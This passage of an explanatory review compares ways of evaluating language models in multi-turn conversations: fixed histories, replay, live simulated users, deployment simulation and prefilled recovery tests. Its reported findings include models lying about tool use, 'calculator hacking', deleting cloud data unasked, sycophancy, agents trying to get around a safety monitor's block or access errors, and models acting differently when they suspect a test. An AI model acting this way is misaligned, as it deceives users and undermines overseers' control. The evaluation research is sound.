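| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Average | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

Zhu and colleagues report that, relative to the original conversations, better histories raised the average score by about 0.21 and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These figures are harder to interpret than the differences in the table because the four models never continued the original histories. The researchers instead compared all four with the same 100 replies, which had an average score of 4.43. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above this reference even after the worse history, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly below it even after the better one. Comparisons with the reference therefore mix the effect of the history with differences in ability. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids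 this problem because the same model continued both.

The only change in ranking was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history and behind it after the worse one, but only by 0.01, far too little to count as a real reversal. The gaps between models changed much more. GPT-5.1 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.37 points after the better history and by 0.84 after the worse one. Models scored closer together after good histories, as the calculation for correct histories also predicts. An evaluator who used only the better history would underestimate how much the choice of model matters when the conversation has gone badly.

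A judge that sees the history might also rate the same reply differently depending on what came before it. Zhu and colleagues checked this by showing the judge the same replies with the histories swapped. Replies written after the better history scored 4.64 with that history and 4.50 with the worse one. Replies written after the worse history scored 4.30 with that history and 3.85 with the better one. The judge scored replies written after the better history higher whichever history it saw, by 0.49 points on average, so the history had changed what the models wrote.

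The better history had the opposite effect on the judge, which scored replies 0.16 points lower on average when it saw that history. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since a weak reply looks worse after good ones. Poor fit may also contribute, because both sets of replies scored lower when shown with a history they weren't written for. Either way, the original difference of 0.33 slightly understates how much the replies themselves had changed.

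With only five conversations, the exact numbers are uncertain. The 20 starting points within a conversation share much of their text, so 100 replies carry less information than 100 separate conversations would. The rewrites were also good or bad on purpose, and two real source models might differ less. Still, the experiment isolates the variable in question unusually well. The facts were identical in both versions, so what the models took over was mostly the quality of the writing. (The rest of the paper uses live conversations with simulated users instead of borrowed histories.)

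### Four methods on the same cases

Chen and colleagues compared fixed histories, replay and live interaction on 200 matched cases from their benchmark TurnFlow. In each scenario, the user adds requirements over several turns, then makes a request that the model should answer in light of everything said before. In one, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop. The plan grows to include daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes. The owner then asks for a rollout plan, and a model passes only if it points out that the bakery can't manage all this.

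The researchers also tested a fourth method, fixed disclosure, in which templates instead of a language model deliver the scenario's facts turn by turn.

| Method | What the target model received | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history scoring | A complete earlier conversation up to the final request | 65 of 200 | 32.5% |
| User-turn replay | User messages from an earlier conversation | 70 of 200 | 35.0% |
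| Live interaction | Messages from a simulated user that responded to its answers | 73 of 200 | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | The scenario's facts, delivered by templates | 87 of 200 | 43.5% |

Fixed disclosure produced the highest pass rate, seven points above live interaction. Chen and colleagues think it makes the test easier because the templates state every fact plainly, whereas a simulated user sometimes leaves out a fact, rephrases it or brings it up at a different moment. By this account, the higher score doesn't mean that templates imitate users better. The cases come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so these pass rates aren't comparable with the 43% to 60% that current models reach on the revised version.

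The other three methods gave similar averages, with only eight passes between the highest and the lowest. It would be easy to conclude that the cheapest method is good enough. But a pass rate doesn't show whether the same cases passed. If $b$ cases pass only under the first method and $c$ cases pass only under the second, then over $n$ cases

$$\text{difference in pass rate} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{share of verdict flips} = \frac{b + c}{n}$$

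Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the first formula but add up in the second. The table's totals are 73 passes in live interaction and 65 under fixed-history scoring, so as few as 8 of the 200 verdicts could have flipped. But if the two methods passed entirely different cases, 138 verdicts (69%) would have flipped.

The number of flips also affects how easily chance could produce the difference. If eight verdicts flipped, all in favor of live interaction, a result that lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If 40 flipped, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Comparing two evaluation methods therefore requires the paired verdicts as well as the averages.

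### Giving one model another model's conversation

Chen and colleagues tested whether a recorded conversation favors the model that produced it. They compared pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario in live interaction and the other had failed it. The source model was the one that had passed in half of the comparisons and the one that had failed in the other half. The target model received either the user messages from the source model's conversation, as in replay, or the whole conversation up to the final request, as in fixed-history scoring. As a control, the researchers gave models their own earlier conversations.

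| Comparison | Replay | Fixed history |
|---|---|---|
| Source passed, target failed: share that became passes | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| Source failed, target passed: share that became failures | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Control with the model's own conversation: share that flipped | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that recorded conversations reflect the source model's behavior, so the test depends on which model produced the recording. The bakery scenario illustrates a plausible mechanism. Suppose the source model had objected when the owner brought up subscription boxes. Under fixed-history scoring, that objection appears as the target model's own earlier answer, so a cheerful rollout plan would contradict it. If the source model had instead welcomed every new idea, those approvals would appear as the target model's own. Under replay, the simulated user's messages may still respond to the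 source model's objections or questions.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that such commitments are hard to undo. They asked models to check and correct their final answers. In scenarios like the bakery, where the plan keeps growing, the models revised 60% of their first drafts, but no failing draft passed after the check.

The percentages also show that flips in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the pass rate. Chen and colleagues don't state how many pairs they tested, but if the number was the same throughout, the smallest that fits all four percentages is 48 in each direction. With 48, replay would have turned 22 failures into passes and 26 passes into failures. That would have changed half of the 96 verdicts but lowered the pass rate only from 50.0% to 45.8%. Fixed-history scoring would have changed 61% of the verdicts, with 30 flips in one direction and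 29 in the other, but raised the pass rate only to 51.0%.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Chen and colleagues' choice of pairs may make the effect look larger than it is. They selected cases in which the target model's verdict differed from the source model's. With only two possible verdicts, any change in the target model's verdict makes it match the source model's, so the direction of the changes adds no evidence of influence beyond the changes themselves.

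Some verdicts would change even without any influence, because language models don't always give the same answer. If a target model passes a certain kind of scenario 40% of the time, purely at random, then retesting the runs it failed will turn 40% of them into passes, and retesting the runs it passed will turn 60% of them into failures. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being unusually good or bad to be less extreme the next time. It produces changes in both directions, so the symmetry of Chen and colleagues' results doesn't rule it out.

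Other evidence suggests that this kind of randomness isn't negligible. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* selected 60 edits that had each made a large difference by changing a single assistant turn, and reran each one twice. The researchers used temperature 0, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible. Even so, only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

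The main argument against random variation is that verdicts almost never changed in the controls, where models received their own conversations. If the changes were mostly random, they should have been common there too. Grading noise is also an unlikely cause, because before the experiments Chen and colleagues had the grader assess the same answers 15 times and removed every scenario in which any verdict changed.

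But the controls have weaknesses too. The paper doesn't say whether they used the same models and scenarios as the other comparisons. Pairs that disagree probably include many borderline scenarios, which a model passes on some runs and fails on others. If the controls included more clear-cut cases, they would flip less often for that reason alone. There may also have been few controls. One flip in 28 cases would give 3.6%, and the true rate could then be as high as about 18%.

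The controls may also have changed too little. If a model received the same conversation that led to its original verdict, fixed-history scoring only required it to regenerate its last answer. A figure of 0.0% would show that the model reaches the same verdict from the same history, but not what happens when it has a different conversation with the same simulated user. If a new conversation of its own flipped the verdict in 40% of cases, most of the apparent influence of the source model would come from having any new conversation.

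A stricter test would compare three conditions on the same target models and scenarios: the original conversation, a new conversation by the same model, and a conversation by another model. It would also include pairs whose verdicts agreed, since only those can show flips away from the source model's result. The extra flips in the third condition compared with the second would measure the source model's influence.

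Even with these doubts, the source model's conversation probably had some effect. The gap between roughly half and almost none is large, and Zhu and colleagues found that history changed the quality of replies in an experiment that didn't select cases by their outcome. It is unclear how often the effect matters in an ordinary benchmark, because the figures of 46% to 63% apply only to cases in which the two models had disagreed. If two models disagree on 30% of scenarios and half of those verdicts flip, 15% of all verdicts change, plus an unknown number among the scenarios on which they agreed.

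## Tests that use a fixed history on purpose

A borrowed history is useful for testing how a model answers next in a given situation, where the earlier answers are part of the situation. It is a poor way to find out how a model would conduct a whole conversation, because earlier answers influence later ones. Suppose the assistant in the hotel example has promised a sea view at the Belmar without checking, and the user writes "great, book it". To find out which models admit the mistake before they book, an evaluator should include that promise in the history given to every model, even models that would never have made it.

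In symbols, let $g(h, a)$ be the grade for answer $a$ after history $h$. Fixed-history scoring estimates

$$S(\pi, d) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\,[g(h, a)]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of histories that the evaluator chose. If the question is about exactly those histories, the estimate has errors from sampling and grading but none from divergence. If the question is about the target model's own future conversations, $d$ should be $d_t^{\pi}$, and recorded histories are only a substitute. OpenAI uses them as a substitute, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Anthropic uses them as the situation itself, to test whether a model recovers from another model's poor answers.

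### Forecasting behavior before release

Before a release, OpenAI has little record of how ordinary users talk with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way around this, in which the new model continues conversations that people had with its predecessor. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

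1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model, X, writes the next answer.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers don't yet track.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
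5. **Compare.** After the release, the same graders go through real conversations with X.

In the paper, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate of misbehavior $c$ when X continues conversations held with Y, and $r_c(X)$ is the real rate once people are using X. Because the conversations are sampled at random, the mix of common and rare requests reflects real use, so the researchers can use the simulated rate directly as a forecast of the real one.

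Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, which included forbidden content, such as hate or sexual content, and dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last answer in each conversation.

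Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. The researchers registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that covers nine of the 20 categories and uses real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three changes of model, a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

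Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. None of the models failed any prompt in that category, so the test predicted no change, while the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Difficult test sets often stop detecting changes once models have learned to pass them. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and the prompts nine times. Both methods use material recorded from real users, so the comparison is evidence for sampling that material at random instead of choosing the hardest cases, but it doesn't compare fixed histories with live interaction.

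The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast that gets the rough order of the categories right will correlate strongly, though, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the rates in the paper is about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's real rates would stay the same.

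The researchers' own test against this no-change forecast was no more favorable to the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about those large changes. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change, and picking them afterwards favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is wrong by definition in those categories.

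A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its prediction in the last row, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

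Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step three. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the audit would have caught it before release. GPT-5.1 did it while continuing conversations in which GPT-5 had not, so a recorded history can bring out a behavior that the source model never had. The behavior has to be fairly common, though. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

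### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. If the environment were perfect, the result would match the real rate apart from chance. For each category, the total error is then a product of two ratios:

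$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares old with new conversations in the same environment. The second compares the test environment with the real one, using the same kind of conversations. If old conversations halved a rate and the test environment doubled it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right.

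The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate answers, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. Without the error caused by the environment, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

That figure is the relevant one for borrowed histories, and it is smaller than the experiments with swapped conversations might suggest. Besides the effect of the older model's answers, it may also reflect differences in what people asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 to do. In the earlier releases, rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions make that comparison less reliable. The researchers now think they should have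 sampled only the most recent conversations.

In later reports, OpenAI reduces the environment's effect by comparing two simulations with each other rather than comparing one with reality. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both the new model and GPT-5.5 continue the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out in their ratio. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The distortion may be unequal for behaviors that depend on a tool, since one model may use the tool much more than the other.

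Continuing to check the forecasts afterwards has been harder. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and warned that some had significant biases. By GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates.

### Histories from much older models

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so histories from a model that answers very differently make a tougher test. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a set of public conversations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in 2023 and 2024. They had three of the GPT-5 models rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were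 right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But for six categories that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. People rarely asked for such work in 2023, and changing the assistant's answers would not add those requests to the data. So old answers alone can't explain WildChat's larger errors.

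In a rare comparison across developers, Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model holds a long conversation with the target model and tries to draw out bad behavior. For the 11 models with both scores, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

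Sheahan and Carroll are cautious about concluding from this match that a single answer to an old prompt is as informative as a long live conversation. Both scores might mainly reflect ordinary failings, such as made-up facts or too much compliance, which better models have fewer of in any kind of test. The models also span a period in which alignment scores were rising, so two different tests could agree just because both rank newer models higher. The match is weak evidence that the tests would rank two models of the same generation in the same order.

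### The next answer and the whole conversation

Deployment simulation weakens the case against using recorded histories to estimate average rates for a model that resembles its predecessor. In the notation of the first section, two successive models from one developer probably have a small $\varepsilon_t$, so their histories diverge slowly. Verdict flips in opposite directions, like those between models that received each other's conversations, also cancel out in a rate over hundreds of thousands of answers. A benchmark that ranks unrelated models on 200 scenarios has neither advantage.

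Many of the histories may also have been too short to drift far. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages. A low average error therefore doesn't rule out larger errors in long conversations, which make up a small part of the average.

Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation because it leaves out how the user and the new model would adapt to each other. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. At the time, the environment was causing most of the large errors, which could have hidden a modest gain. The negative result is still useful, because if the new models had regularly taken conversations in very different directions, forecasts from old conversations should have failed more often than they did.

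Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only a rate per answer, not how the bad answers are spread across conversations. Suppose 20 out of 100,000 answers encourage a delusion. They could be single remarks to 20 people, or 20 answers in a row to one person who is losing touch with reality. The second case is far more dangerous, but an evaluator who regenerates one answer per conversation can't tell the two apart. For mental health, OpenAI also runs longer tests with simulated users.

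### When one answer takes hundreds of steps

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times before it gives its next answer, and the results of those calls depend on files and services that have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the original turn with the new one and guessed which was real. It picked the simulated turn as the real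 one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from chance.

The original run helps most when the new model makes the same calls as the old one. When the new model makes different calls, the simulator has to infer what would have happened, much as a simulated user does. So the history before the turn is fixed, but the turn itself is a live interaction with a simulated environment, and the new model can still diverge from the original run during it.

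OpenAI used this set-up again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last turn of 54,218 internal tasks. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. If the flags were independent, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. Fixed histories work well for this kind of question because the test compared only what each model did next from the same point in the same tasks.

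One reason to use real conversations is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In the ChatGPT study, the simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional evaluations. In the coding simulation, however, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original work.

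Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. To check this, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had written that it suspected one, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### Recovering from another model's answers

Anthropic's page on user wellbeing describes a test that deliberately keeps an older model's answers in the conversation, whereas an evaluator making a forecast hopes those answers won't affect the result. The company takes real conversations between users and older Claude models, which the users shared through a feedback button, and has a newer model continue them. It calls this prefilling. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, the older models had sometimes responded poorly, and the newer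 model has to change direction even though the poor answers appear as its own. Users can create the same situation by reopening an old chat after a company has switched to a new model.

Anthropic published results from three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. The figures are the percentage of appropriate responses.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
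| Multi-turn scenarios | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 |

The models were almost equal on single messages, but Opus 4.5 was 55 points ahead of Opus 4.1 when they had to continue an older model's conversation. An evaluator who ran only the single-message test would have missed nearly all of the improvement. As Anthropic points out, the bottom row doesn't measure how often the models respond well in conversations of their own. The rows also use different conversations, so the 91% and the 86% don't show that recovery was easier for Opus 4.5 than an ordinary conversation.

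These models are no longer current, and newer ones have not improved in every respect. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had some regressions in how they respond when users discuss suicide and self-harm. It said that changing the standing instructions on its website had largely fixed these regressions. The tests in the table left those instructions out to show the models' own tendencies, so their results can also differ from what users experience.

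OpenAI starts some of its tests for agents at a similar point. In one, the history ends just after a safety monitor has blocked an action, and the test checks whether the agent accepts this or looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, the agent faces a warning or an access error from the software. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An evaluator who waited for such moments to arise naturally might need thousands of runs to collect enough of them, but starting from them means the results don't show how often each agent would run into a block.

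### Two results on sycophancy

Anthropic's two kinds of test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, seem to contradict each other. In live audits, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. But when the same three models continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

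The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the audit figures are relative to Opus 4.1, and Anthropic gives no prefilling result on sycophancy for that model. Opus 4.5 could also be much better than Opus 4.1 at recovering, even if it recovers only 10% of the time. Anthropic selected the suicide and self-harm conversations for poor answers but did not do so for sycophancy. If some of the sycophancy conversations contained little to correct, the 10% figure understates the model's ability.

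The rest can be explained by the difference between starting to flatter and stopping. Let $e$ be the chance that a model gives a sycophantic answer when its previous answer was fine, and let $c$ be the chance that it corrects course when its previous answer was sycophantic. The chance $b_t$ that answer $t$ is sycophantic then follows

$$b_{t+1} = (1 - b_t)\,e + b_t\,(1 - c)$$

A live audit begins with a clean history, so a model that rarely becomes sycophantic (a low $e$) does well even if it also rarely recovers (a low $c$). Prefilling starts the model just after a sycophantic answer, so it measures $c$. Suppose one model has an $e$ of 1% and a $c$ of 10%, and another has 4% and 37%. (The values of $c$ are those of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the values of $e$ are invented.) The first model does better in a conversation of its own, where its tenth answer is sycophantic 6% of the time, compared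 with 10% for the second. It does much worse if both models take over right after a sycophantic answer, because its tenth answer is then sycophantic 37% of the time, while the second model's rate is still 10%.

Real models react to the whole history, so two numbers can't describe them fully. But Anthropic's account of its training supports the same conclusion. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 to make it warmer. A warm model that seldom starts flattering may still be reluctant to tell a user that its own last ten answers were wrong.

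## Scripts that adjust to the model's answers

In some tests, the target model's answers can change one part of the user's side of the conversation, while the rest stays fixed. The table below lists these methods from least to most change allowed, and the last comes closest to a freely prompted simulated user.

| Method | What the target model's answers can change | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
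| Patience limit | When the conversation ends | Replies to anything the model says |
| Question rewriting | Pronouns and similar references in a recorded question | Some natural wording, and answers to the model's questions |
| Staged disclosure | The order and wording of a fixed set of facts | Most reactions to mistakes |
| Rule-governed user | What the user does next | Identical messages for every model, and sensible replies where no rule fits |

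### Ending the conversation early

EvolIF, a benchmark by Jia and colleagues, tests whether models keep following instructions as a conversation moves between topics. A program tracks the user's current topic, the instruction for that topic, and the constraints within the instruction, such as "exactly three bullet points". At each turn, the program randomly continues the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and it adds, changes or removes constraints. A language model turns the result into a user message in one of 500 styles. Automatic checks test whether the message states the right topic and constraints, and a human annotator steps in if the message keeps failing them.

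None of these steps uses the target model's answers, so the messages amount to a script. They still fit after divergence because they refer to the user's own earlier requests. In one conversation, the user asks for a song about a new playground, then asks for it to start with the word "kids", moves on to a restaurant description, and later returns to the playground to ask for 12 bullet points. These requests make sense whatever the song was like. The grader also checks each answer against the tracked constraints instead of a recorded answer, so divergence doesn't change what counts as correct.

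The target model's answers affect only how long the conversation lasts. The user starts with three patience points and loses one whenever an answer breaks a constraint. A fully correct answer restores all three, so the conversation ends only after three failures in a row. If the model asks a clarifying question, the next user message doesn't address it, and the question probably counts as a failure because it doesn't meet the constraints.

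Jia and colleagues chose the patience limit of 3 for practical reasons and say there is no agreed standard. The choice can affect both the ranking and the gaps between models. On a score that adds up the share of constraints met at each turn, Grok-4-Fast ranked fourth of ten models with a patience of 1 but sixth with a patience of 2 or 3, although the models around it had similar scores. GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5.0 to 11.9 points as patience rose from 1 to 3.

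The limit also affects the benchmark's stability score, which is the average share of a conversation's turns that get a fully correct answer. Since the last three answers before the user gives up are failures by definition, a conversation of $N$ turns can score at most $(N-3)/N$. That is 62.5% for eight turns and 85% for twenty. The stopping rule therefore accounts for part of the gap between GPT-5 (66.4%, about 19 turns on average) and Llama 4 Maverick (39.4%, about 8 turns).

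### Rewriting questions that have lost their reference

Li and colleagues at Princeton, who found that 23% of recorded questions became invalid under replay, also designed an algorithm to try to repair them. The algorithm keeps the recorded question but changes words that no longer refer to the right thing. It relies on coreference resolution, software that works out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing.

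1. Put the recorded question after two different histories, one with the recorded answers and one with the model's own.
2. Run coreference resolution on both and list what the question's pronouns and phrases refer to in each.
3. Compare the lists. Two references count as the same if their first mentions share at least one word.
4. If the lists differ, replace the pronoun or phrase with the name from the recorded history, and ask the rewritten question.

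The loose test in step three avoids false alarms. If the recorded answer was "an elderly Chinese lady and a little boy" and the model says "elderly Chinese lady", "she" in the next question still refers to the same person.

Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand and found that the algorithm detected invalid questions with 72% precision and 72% recall. Many false alarms concerned pronouns for the passage's main character, which did little harm because the model can resolve these pronouns from the passage. The algorithm correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it detected. The most common error was bad grammar, as when "Did they arrest him for doing this?" became "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

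Multiplying recall by the share of correct rewrites gives about 49%, so the algorithm repaired roughly half of the questions it was meant to detect. If the recall figure covers only unresolved references, which were 44% of invalid questions, the algorithm repaired about a fifth of all invalid questions.

Rewriting the recorded questions brought the test slightly closer to human judgment. Plain replay already ranked the four models correctly, and rewriting did not change the ranking. On individual passages, rewriting agreed with people more often than plain replay did for four of the six pairs of models and less often for the other two, and agreement stayed below 70% throughout. Across all questions, no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points. Rewriting also leaves the topics of the recorded questions unchanged.

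The researchers also tried replacing each flagged question with a version that people had written to make sense on its own. In most cases, this agreed less well with the human results than the software's substitutions did, even though those were clumsy. The human-written versions were longer and added details that misled the models. One question about a cricketer's other notable matches gained the words "besides on 9 November 2009", and the model then answered incorrectly. Current chat models would probably handle long questions better than these older systems, which were trained on short ones.

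Substitution can also give away information. When the model couldn't name Frenzal Rhomb's first song, substitution would change "How did it fare?" to "How did 'Punch in the Face' fare?" This would tell the model the title it had just failed to find, which a live user would not have known either.

In the hotel example, rewriting would turn "book the second one" into "book the Belmar". This works well if the model listed the same hotels in a different order, provided the software detects that "the second one" now means the Castelo. If the model instead responded with a question about the budget, the new message is clear but leaves the question unanswered, and it names a hotel that the model was supposed to find.

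Some invalid messages can't be fixed by clarifying what they refer to. If the model didn't commit prematurely, a developer's complaint that it did is undeserved, however clearly the complaint names the commit. "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?" is odd if nobody has mentioned mumps, and a clearer pronoun wouldn't help. If the model has already given the recorded answer to "anything else?", the question has a new correct answer, even though its words still mean the same thing. To handle such cases, the evaluator has to let the user send a different message.

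### Revealing a task piece by piece

In staged disclosure, the script fixes what the user will tell the model but not when. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits tasks from existing single-message benchmarks into pieces called shards. One task is a school mathematics problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more shards give his opponent, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

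A language model proposed the splits. The researchers then gave models all the pieces of a task at once, in normal and in shuffled order, and discarded the task if the score in either order was below 80% of the original. The shuffled test matters because every piece after the first has to make sense in any position. The researchers reviewed the remaining tasks by hand.

During the test, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sends the overall goal first, then at each turn picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rephrases it lightly. If the target model asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can give his speed next. With five pieces, the four after the goal can come in 24 possible orders, compared with one in a recorded script. But the simulated user can reveal at most one piece per turn, so a model that asks two questions at once gets at most one answer. The simulated user also isn't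 told to point out mistakes, and rarely did. In two of the six task types, summarizing documents and describing tables, no language model plays the user.

Chen and colleagues therefore class the benchmark as non-reactive, along with tests that use scripted users, whereas Laban and colleagues chose a language model so that the next piece could respond to the target model's questions. Both descriptions are partly right, because the order and wording of the messages can depend on the answers but their content can't. When there are only two pieces, the order is fixed too. A model that assumes Jay's snowballs never melt and one that asks about melting will both eventually receive the melting rate, and neither will be told whether it made a good or a bad guess.

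This restriction makes the simulated user dependable. In the conference version of their study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) manually checked conversations from four task types. They found that about 96% of user messages revealed exactly one complete piece and 98% fitted the conversation. Errors affected the validity of only about 2% of the conversations.

### What staged disclosure found

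Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, repeating each task ten times per condition. Average scores were 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces than when it arrived in one message. GPT-4.1's scores fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on coding tasks and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so rewording the tasks explains little of the drop.

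The researchers divided the drop into two parts. *Aptitude* is the score a model reaches in its best runs on a task (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. These measures are coarse on pass/fail tasks, where a model that solves a problem in six of ten runs scores 100 on both. The result mainly means that models could still solve most problems some of the time, but solved fewer of them consistently.

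Early guesses may be part of the cause. In coding and mathematics, models that first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Task difficulty may also have affected when models first attempted an answer, so timing alone might not explain the gap. Fixed-history scoring can't measure early guessing.

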